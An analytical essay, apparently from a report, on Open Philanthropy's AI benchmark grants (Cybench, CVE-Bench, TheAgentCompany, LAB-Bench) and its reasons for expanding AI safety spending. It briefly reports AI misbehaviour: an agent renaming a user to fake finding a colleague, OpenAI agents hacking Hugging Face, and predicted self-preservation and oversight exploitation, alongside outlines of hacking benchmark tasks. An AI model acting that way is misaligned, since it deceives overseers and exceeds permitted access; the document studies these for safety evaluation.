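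Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which received one of the call's largest grants, produced the benchmark *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). Its 40 tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of hackers search a deliberately flawed system for a secret string, the flag. In one task, a website requires a username, a password and a one-time password. A file on the site reveals the first two, and a programming mistake lets the attacker bypass the third. An agent scores one point for finding the flag and zero otherwise.

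They measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in the competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best of the eight models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The models had one attempt and 15 steps for each task. With three attempts and a more flexible way of entering commands, Claude solved 20%.

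The researchers also broke tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the whole tasks but got 47% on the smaller questions, more than any other model. Open Philanthropy had asked for this kind of gradual scale, but it didn't produce a clear ranking, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview each came first on a different measure.

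Researchers were still using Cybench in August 2026. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes tests of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on Cybench and three other sets of hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol then analyzed the records of each attempt to see how the agent had approached the task. This is a good use for an old benchmark, but a high score on Cybench now means less than it did in 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training, but the organizers have published detailed solutions, and newer models may well have been trained on them.

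It is hard to say how much of Cybench the grant made possible. Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work, but Good Ventures dates the award to July 2024, the month before the paper came out. Either Open Philanthropy had promised the money well before then, or the group had done much of the work without it.

### Real websites

Through the same call, Open Philanthropy recommended $800,000 for work on hacking benchmarks led by Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois. His group's benchmark, CVE-Bench, was partly a response to Cybench. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) argued that contest puzzles are too far removed from real attacks. The group rebuilt 40 real web applications, each with a known security flaw of "critical" severity. One is a WordPress site whose online-course plugin fails to check permissions, so a stranger can delete data.

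An agent succeeds if it does any of eight kinds of damage, such as taking the site offline, stealing a secret table or logging in as the administrator. In the easier version, the agent first gets a short public description of the flaw. Each application took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to set up and break into, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole set.

In the first tests, with the description and five attempts, the agent built for Cybench broke into only one out of 40 applications (2.5%). A team of agents with specialized hacking tools broke into 13%.

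Eleven months later, OpenAI reported a CVE-Bench score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in its system card, the report on a model's tests that a company publishes at release, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results on the benchmark. OpenAI apparently ran 34 of the 40 tasks, so the model failed only three or four. With so little room for higher scores, the benchmark can hardly distinguish the strongest models.

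The 90% score calls for some caution because OpenAI used the original version of the benchmark, and a later audit found faults in how that version judged success. Kang's group fixed the faults in version 2.0 and then changed one of the eight goals in version 2.1. But the same faults were present when the best agents scored 13%, so they can't easily explain the whole rise.

In April 2025, nine months after the call had closed, Kang received another $265,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* still attributes this grant to the call. A benchmark evidently needs work after publication, and a funder that pays only for the first version may end up with an unreliable one.

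### A simulated company

The Carnegie Mellon grant paid for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company with file storage, a code repository, a project planner and a chat system. Agents work through 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. Some tasks require them to get information from colleagues played by another language model. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) acknowledges the grant, and its subtitle repeats the call's phrase about consequential real-world tasks.

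Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. The agent's score on a task is

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ if it finishes the whole task.

An agent that earns six of eight points gets 0.375, and one that earns all eight gets 1. Scores rise gradually toward one half and then jump, which rewards completing the task but makes it harder to see when an agent is close to doing so.

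The best of the twelve models in the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. This implies it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed. GPT-4o finished 8.6%, so the benchmark separated these models well. Gemini averaged about 27 steps and $4 per task.

The failures were often strange by human standards. Agents got stuck on a welcome message they only had to close. One couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it renamed another user to match. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier.

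Open Philanthropy had been willing to accept ten or twenty very hard tasks with human graders. Xu and colleagues chose many tasks that a computer could mostly grade, and they concede that this kept the tasks fairly straightforward. They also had no money to test human professionals for comparison. They warn readers not to conclude from the scores that a whole job is about to disappear. TheAgentCompany is a much more realistic test than finding a café on a map, but it doesn't show how close agents are to replacing office workers, the question the call had started from.

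### Biology

LAB-Bench, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, tests skills that biologists use every day, such as reading figures, searching databases and planning experiments. In one part, the model must identify how to correct a laboratory procedure that was changed so that it would fail. The questions are multiple-choice, which makes them easy to grade but allows lucky guesses.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 models were close to the maximum score on some parts of LAB-Bench and better than human experts on others, but still had difficulty looking things up in biological databases. The new version of the benchmark has about 1,900 tasks. Most require the model to write its own answer, and many require it to find the right paper or file first. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the old version, so there is again room to distinguish between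 them.

The grant for this work, $2,946,250 over two years, is the largest traceable to the call (entry: Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*). Adding this grant and Kang's two to the fourteen benchmark grants already traced brings the total to $17.7 million and lowers the universities' share from 76% to 63%.

### Who uses the benchmarks

Berger wrote in March 2025 that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the funded benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

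The evidence that the two companies used these benchmarks is fairly good. Laurent and colleagues report that OpenAI wrote its own version of LAB-Bench's laboratory procedure questions in 2024, without the multiple-choice answers. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 results as evidence that models had become better than people at planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. OpenAI also later used CVE-Bench. The evidence for governments is weaker, since it consists of Open Philanthropy's own statement in its 2025 call that government institutes had run Cybench and LAB-Bench on new models before release.

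Being used is also a low standard for a benchmark, since a company can publish a score in a system card without letting it affect the release. To show that the benchmarks did what Open Philanthropy hoped, we would need a case in which a company or government acted differently because of a result.

### The survey before the launch

Cotra expected the benchmarks to speed up AI development. Better measurements might show companies new commercial uses and attract investment, or let researchers see more quickly which designs and training methods work. But she thought the benefits were greater. If very powerful AI was coming soon, good tests would convince people of it. Such tests would also allow precautions that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

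She was worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people could each take a risky step, the most optimistic of them tends to take it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake. So by early September 2023 she had written to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on preventing an AI catastrophe. She asked them whether the call would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else she could do with her time.

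Thirty people answered:

| Overall view of the call | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the call, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favor, so nonresponse can't reverse the result, though the choice of whom to ask might. Cotra tried to include academics, company researchers, policy experts and well-known pessimists, but everyone came from the community that already worried about AI catastrophe. Those who replied included her husband, Christiano, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

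The respondents were also less comfortable than the totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 of the 30 were favorable, and 11 said they were torn. Several explained what would change their minds:

- Oliver Habryka thought it depended on how much research on powerful agents the call would pay for. A $5 million training run across many games seemed bad to him, but smaller runs costing under $1 million were probably fine.
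- Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities than about tests of useful ones, because they have less to do with making AI more capable in general.
- Nate Soares had no overall view. He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed a danger.

Open Philanthropy's later choices fit two of these comments. Most of its benchmark grants were too small to pay for large training runs, and in 2025 it limited new benchmarks to ones that measure abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

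The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the wishes of most of her colleagues, but much weaker evidence about whether the benchmarks would speed up AI, because the respondents were predicting the effects of projects that nobody had yet proposed.

### Grants to professors who build agents

In July 2024, a critic on an online forum objected that at least two of the benchmark grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton described his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main project was an open-source agent for writing software.

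Open Philanthropy's rules excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent, but they allowed grantees to improve an agent incidentally while showing what current models could do. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call, told applicants that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

One commenter who replied to the critic accepted that a grant might subsidize the rest of a professor's work or show that the funder had chosen someone with poor judgment. But the commenter thought it was unusually easy to check whether a benchmark was any good, and said that some capabilities work was among the most useful things anyone could do. They also argued that developers would have found other targets without these benchmarks, while the public might not have found another way to understand what was happening. The commenter still had mild doubts about the grants, mostly because projects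 like these are often underwhelming.

The argument that developers would have found other targets anyway is the most important one, but it is weaker for better benchmarks. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of realistic, difficult work because so few existed. The better a grantee filled that gap, the less likely it is that a developer would have found an equally good target elsewhere.

The critic also asked whether the sums were reasonable, since Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for six months of work on a mathematics benchmark. The commenter thought the grants looked normal by academic standards. Xu and colleagues later reported that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks for TheAgentCompany. The Carnegie Mellon grant would come to about $180 an hour if all of it had paid for that work, but it presumably also covered experiments and other research.

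### What a developer gains

TheAgentCompany supports the critic's argument. Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenHands, the later name of the agent that Neubig's company was building. Developers could use their account of its failures, such as the welcome message it couldn't close, as a list of things to fix. They also suspect that agents are better at programming than at office work partly because well-known benchmarks have led developers to focus on programming. If they are right, a well-known benchmark of office work should lead developers to focus more on office tasks.

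Developers did take an interest in TheAgentCompany. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses it as the base of an environment for general-purpose agents, citing its realism and the large number of actions it offers.

The best evidence on how developers respond comes from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in Python programs. In the year after its release in October 2023, the top score on its most popular subset rose from 3% to 43%. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) then tested leading agents on more than 600 similar tasks in JavaScript, most of which also required looking at an image. Narasimhan is a co-author, so the Princeton grant may have helped pay for this work.

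Several of the agents relied so heavily on Python that they couldn't run without a major redesign. One of them depended on prior knowledge of the specific programs in SWE-bench. Another scored 0% on practice tasks until the researchers rewrote part of it. The best result was 12%, from SWE-agent, which some of the same researchers had built.

A benchmark can therefore attract a lot of work, but part of the rise in scores comes from fitting agents to the test, so the scores overstate the acceleration. But Yang and colleagues also adapted SWE-agent to JavaScript, gave one version a web browser, and offered advice on designing agents that work in many languages. Their work on measurement therefore also helps people build agents, as the critic feared.

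Benchmarks can also help developers more directly, as training material. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which has no known link to Open Philanthropy, recommends its test of cyberattack investigation for this purpose because the test rewards individual steps as well as the final answer. Cybench's smaller questions and TheAgentCompany's checkpoints could be used the same way. The gradual scoring that Open Philanthropy wanted also gives a model more to learn from.

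FutureHouse is the clearest case of a grantee that wanted both effects. Its mission is to build semi-autonomous AI scientists, and Laurent and colleagues, many of whom now work at the company Edison Scientific, hope their benchmark will help advance AI tools for research. A test of whether AI can do biology is as useful to people who want AI to do biology as it is to people who fear engineered pandemics.

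The objection also applies to some of the work funded through the 2025 technical safety call. One of Huan Sun's two grants at Ohio State is for studying the basic limits of language models, and finding a way around those limits would probably make the models more capable.

How much this work speeds up AI development depends on the developer. A large AI company can write its own tests and training tasks, as OpenAI did with the laboratory questions, so 40 or 175 public tasks probably add little. Academic and open-source groups can't afford to write as many of their own, so they are likely to gain more.

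### What a regulator gains

Zhang and colleagues admitted that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway, with all its code. They argued that governments considering how to regulate AI needed evidence, and that other researchers could check and extend the results. OpenAI and the British institute had their own hacking tests, but outsiders could not run them.

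Cybench also argues that the added risk was minimal because similar tools were already public. This is reasonable, but it weakens the paper's first argument, because if Cybench added little for attackers, it may also have added less for governments. The strongest reply is that Cybench measures difficulty against human teams, which helps a regulator much more than a hacker. An official who knows nothing about cryptography can understand that a model has solved a contest task that took the best team five hours.

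CVE-Bench shows both the value of such evidence and how quickly it goes out of date. In March 2025, the best agents failed to exploit at least 87% of the serious website flaws in the benchmark. A government reassured by that result would have been badly wrong within a year, which is close to what Soares feared. Repeated testing would have given it one of the clearest public signs of how fast hacking ability was improving. That benefit depends on somebody rerunning the test and being ready to act on the results, and a grant for building a benchmark doesn't fund that work.

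### Evidence that could separate the two effects

Rising scores fit both views, since they would rise whether a benchmark caused the progress or only recorded it. It would help to compare skills that got a prominent new benchmark with similar skills that didn't. If agents improved equally fast at both, the benchmark probably made little difference. But researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills they already expect to improve, which could bias the comparison.

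Private tasks would help show whether an agent's progress on a benchmark is real. If the agent improves on the public tasks but not on similar ones its developer has never seen, the developer has mostly optimized for the test. Improvement on both is real progress, though the benchmark may not have caused it. Companies could further clarify the benchmark's role by disclosing whether they train on it or on close copies of it.

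Open Philanthropy told applicants that keeping a benchmark private could, in some cases, reduce the risk of speeding up AI development. Cybench, CVE-Bench and TheAgentCompany are all public. A private version would still let a government test new models and would give developers much less to train on, but outsiders would have to trust whoever ran it.

To judge the benchmarks' benefits, we would also want to know whether their results changed anyone's mind. According to Coefficient Giving, the expert forecasting panel funded by the impacts call was still forthcoming when the call closed. If the members of such a panel made forecasts before and after a major benchmark result, we could see whether skeptics and worried experts moved closer together. Open Philanthropy had wanted the benchmarks to bring about this agreement, which is of no particular use to someone building an agent.

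## The reasons the funder gave for spending more

Between 2016 and 2026, the funder's leaders explained several times why they were spending the amount they did on AI safety. They were usually also trying to attract staff, grantees or other donors, so their accounts were not neutral. The timing of their statements also matters, because a reason first given after the money was granted is weaker evidence of why it was granted than one given beforehand.

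### A 10% chance within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that the organization planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that somebody would develop transformative AI by 2036. He expected the consequences to be mostly good but feared a global catastrophe through misuse or an accident. In Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, the funder conceded that its view of the odds was "very contentious".

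Berger later said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the probability was low but the outcome would be so big that it deserved attention. Berger and Oehlsen recall, though, that few projects were obviously useful at first. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the governance program, wrote in 2020 that he did not know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutions and training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run summer program that later became MATS and had five fellows in its first cohort.

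Karnofsky's 2016 estimate can't explain why spending doubled in 2025. By then, nine of the 20 years had passed without transformative AI. If the chance was the same every year and totaled 10%, only about 6% was left for the remaining eleven years. He had said "at least" 10% and may not have thought the chance was constant, but the funder must still have learned something after 2016 that led it to spend so much more.

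### "Too slow"

Before the technical safety call opened, Favaloro, who was setting up the new technical team, wrote on a forum that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work, partly because it was hard to hire people with technical knowledge. He added that staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. He had already hired some junior grantmakers and expected to publish an open call within a few months.

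If excellent projects were scarce, extra grantmakers would have had little to approve, unless good projects often don't exist until a funder asks for them. An open call is a reasonable way to test whether that is the case.

Berger published his review of 2024 in March 2025, a month after the call opened. He wrote that the technical team's spending that year had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up. He gave two causes:

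- **Hiring.** Open Philanthropy had struggled to find qualified senior people. It looked for an experienced outsider to lead the technical grants and failed to hire one. Favaloro took over in late 2024 from Cotra, who had decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities.
- **Disappointing returns.** Earlier technical grants had achieved less than the funder hoped. It was then slow to notice that better AI systems were changing what such grants could achieve.

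Berger's admission is more believable than praise would have been, but it was easy for him to make. He had spent most of his time at the organization on global health, so other people had presumably made many of the decisions he was criticizing. Saying that the old pace was too slow also helps to justify the new one.

Berger was much more positive about current technical research. For years, people who worried about AI had predicted that advanced systems would try to preserve themselves or exploit the limits of human oversight. Researchers could do little more than argue about this until systems became capable of it. Now they could look for the behavior in a real model, try a remedy and test the model again. Berger called the evidence for the predicted risks suggestive but not conclusive, and expected the returns to this research to keep growing.

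Policy had gone badly by comparison. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The US Senate's much-discussed forums on AI had not led to any meaningful law in 2024. A better-organized lobby now opposed safety rules, and France had renamed the next international AI safety summit and pushed safety aside. Berger had not foreseen so much opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overstepping.

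This was probably not a reason to spend more in total. It could justify moving money from policy to technical research, or spending more on policy because the other side had become stronger. The funder still expected its governance grants to grow in 2026.

Berger wrote only that timelines, meaning estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive, had "seemingly shortened". Whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster was still a "central (and open) question". He said the answer depended heavily on whether his staff could find enough projects that would use the money quickly and well.

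### Later explanations

Berger and Oehlsen made a fuller case later in 2025. They wrote that the 2016 estimate had once seemed very bold, and that some of the funder's early views now looked accurate or even conservative. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by June 2033, though this isn't quite the same thing as transformative AI. Karnofsky had given a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

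They also pointed to spending on AI data centers, which had passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level, and to models that had misbehaved even in fairly simple training. They thought that opportunities for donors had grown, that the field still badly lacked people and institutions, and that society had to build new fields of research "on a deadline".

The last essay in the series, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), appeared on 2 October. Berger wrote it with Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, according to Open Philanthropy's November newsletter. They argued that this was a uniquely good moment for new donors to enter the field. That may well have been true, but we would expect to find the same claim in a fundraising appeal even if it were false.

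In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each time it hadn't. Continued fast progress now looked to him like the default, though he added in a footnote that such extrapolation can also drive bubbles. He also wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and that the AI boom would probably bring a surge of new philanthropy.

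The most recent account is Coefficient Giving's post of September 2026. Its author began leading the AI safety and biosecurity grants 18 months earlier, which identifies her as Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president. Berger announced in March 2025 that Oehlsen would add AI to her oversight of biosecurity that month, and her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, confirms that she leads both. The post appeared on the day the funder launched a call for founders of new AI safety organizations. The web page for that call, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, was online by 9 September.

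Oehlsen wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. Her own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of the technology. She also expected a wave of new donors, though she did not know its size or timing. She thought money today was worth more than money in two years because organizations need "calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

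Her account and the earlier ones contain three arguments for spending more now, each with different weaknesses: less time remains, each dollar buys more than it used to, and more money is coming later.

### Less time remains

Suppose a funder has $3 billion for AI safety and expects transformative AI in 15 years. Spending the money evenly over that time would mean $200 million a year. If the funder later comes to expect it in five years, it can spend $600 million a year, and any money still unspent when transformative AI arrives will be too late to help.

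The forecasts could be wrong. A funder in a hurry approves weaker projects, and if AI takes until 2045, the funder will regret some of that spending. Oehlsen responds that most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. This partly addresses the concern, but a project worth funding in 2025 could still be better in 2028, after more thought.

The size of the donors' fortune is a better answer. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal wealth at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures. The $351 million that the funder committed to AI safety in 2025 was less than 2% of the combined total, so even if the whole sum was a mistake, Tuna and Moskovitz would have plenty left in 2045. The $1 billion forecast for 2026 is nearly 5%, and several years of mistaken spending at that rate would be a more serious loss.

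Shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster only on work that can be finished in time. If transformative AI is three years away, doubling the number of students who start a five-year doctorate won't achieve much. Coefficient Giving seems to have recognized this. In 2025, Claire Zabel set up a team there to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams kept hedging across different timelines.

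### Each dollar buys more

It makes sense to spend more than before when grants can pay for experiments on real misbehavior and earlier ones could pay only for theory. But Berger expected the returns to keep rising, which, taken alone, is a reason to wait. If the same money would uncover twice as many flaws next year, a patient donor should save it until then.

One reply is that the donor can't wait forever, because the research has to be done before transformative AI arrives. The second argument therefore depends on the first. Another reply is that grants made now make later grants more valuable. MATS has grown from a single cohort of five fellows to several cohorts a year of around 100 each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If donors had waited for returns to improve before funding anyone, there would have been far fewer researchers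 to fund in 2025. This reply is convincing for training programs and new laboratories, but less so for a benchmark that is out of date within a year or two.

The returns are also hard to judge. In March 2025, Berger blamed the slow pace partly on disappointing results from past technical grants. In September 2026, he told Smith that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". By then, OpenAI had brought in two organizations after its agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face, and one of them was Redwood Research, which the funder had helped to start. Both judgments could be right, since a research group may take years to become useful. But if the funder's view of old grants can change this much, it can't be very sure about new ones.

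A dollar may now buy less work, because Oehlsen's team encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented people. If a researcher who used to cost $200,000 now costs $300,000, the grant grows by half and pays for the same work. Higher pay might attract someone who would otherwise have joined an AI company, but some of the growth in spending in 2026 probably reflects higher salaries.

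### More money is coming later

The expected money is mostly in the shares of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners of those assets spend a tenth of that each year, they will spend roughly $40 billion annually. Some money had already begun to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), compared with the roughly $7.6 million it disbursed in 2024.

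Expecting other people to spend more soon can be a reason to spend more now. If money is plentiful in 2028, an extra dollar won't make much difference then, but today it can help an organization grow enough to use the later money. A group of ten people can't sensibly take on a budget of $50 million, but perhaps it could after two years of hiring managers and training staff.

The danger is that the group grows but the new donors never appear. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for checking AI companies would depend on the value of those companies, and could shrink just when the checks mattered most. Redwood's latest funding covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three. If AI shares fall before those grants run out, both may have larger payrolls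 and fewer donors willing to fund them.

Good Ventures' fortune comes mainly from Facebook, so it could cover part of the gap. Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which *Forbes India* estimated at $500 million, is only about 2% of their wealth. Even if the wave brought only a tenth of the forecast $40 billion a year, that would be $4 billion a year, more than eleven times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

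Much of the money may go elsewhere, though. The OpenAI Foundation's plans include disease research, jobs and community programs, and its work on "AI resilience" includes protecting young users and preparing for pandemics. Some new donors are also unsuitable for some grantees. For example, an organization that investigates OpenAI would have good reason to hesitate before taking money from people who own OpenAI shares.

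### Which reasons came first

The technical call opened in February 2025, and the funder's AI safety commitments more than doubled that year. The table compares those dates with the earliest clear statement of each reason in the accounts above and the call.

| Reason | Earliest clear statement | Compared with the 2025 rise |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2016 | Years before |
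| Too few grantmakers | Before February 2025 | Shortly before |
| Predicted failures can now be studied in real models | February 2025 | As it began |
| Timelines have shortened | March 2025, tentatively | As it began |
| Policy progress has disappointed | March 2025 | As it began |
| New donors are coming | March 2026 | After |
| Organizations need time to grow before the new money arrives | September 2026 | After |

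Easing the shortage of grantmakers is the best-supported explanation for the 2025 rise in spending. Favaloro described the shortage beforehand, and spending rose after Open Philanthropy hired people. The change in technical research is also a plausible cause, since Open Philanthropy built its February call around experiments on existing models.

The evidence that shorter timelines were a reason for spending more is more mixed. Early in 2025, one of the funder's goals was to prepare for the possibility that transformative AI was close. But in March 2026 Berger wrote that its leaders had been paying more attention to this possibility "in recent months". He also recalled what may have been a lull in AI progress in mid-2025, when the technical team was busy approving grants. Shorter timelines therefore probably mattered less in 2025 than Oehlsen's later account might suggest.

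The prospect of new donors appears too late in the record to explain spending in 2025, but it could help explain 2026. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, even though he already knew that timelines looked shorter, that Good Ventures was eager to give and that new money was likely. Those reasons were apparently not enough to make him expect a big increase. That spring, two of Oehlsen's colleagues led a project to speed up grantmaking, and a typical grant came to need active approval from only one person besides its investigator. This again suggests that the funder's limited capacity to make grants held spending back, though Oehlsen and her colleagues may also have become more worried over the summer.

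Tuna and Moskovitz would have needed to spend more on something even if nobody's AI timelines had changed, because they want to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching the rate of giving this requires, but *Forbes India* reports that the fortune keeps growing. They gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, about 3% of some $21 billion, so the fortune will grow whenever it earns more than that.

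General growth in the funder's spending could explain roughly half of the rise in AI safety spending. AI safety, excluding governance, received about 26% of the funder's money in 2024. If that share had stayed the same while the total grew to $1 billion, AI safety would have received about $260 million in 2025, some $90 million more than the year before. The actual rise was $183 million. The other half came from AI safety's larger share of the total, which needs a reason specific to AI. This estimate probably overstates the effect of general growth, because the total grew partly as a result of the AI grants.

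Explanations written after the event can't settle why spending rose. In March 2025, Berger described failed hiring, a slow response to new evidence and an expansion that might not work. A year later, in Coefficient Giving's letter, he wrote that the funder had seen early in 2025 that money and talent were the new bottlenecks, and that the technical team had responded with its call for proposals. He did not mention the new grantmakers when he explained the rise. The second account may all be true, but he wrote it knowing that the expansion had succeeded, and it is easier to pick out the reasons for a success in hindsight.

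Even an honest and complete recollection would not be enough to show why spending grew. The new staff, the call, the better models and the donors' wish to give faster all came within a few months of one another, and nobody can remember what would have happened without one of them. The budget advice that Open Philanthropy gave Good Ventures in early 2025 would be better evidence, particularly if it included how much the staff expected to spend if good applications were scarce.
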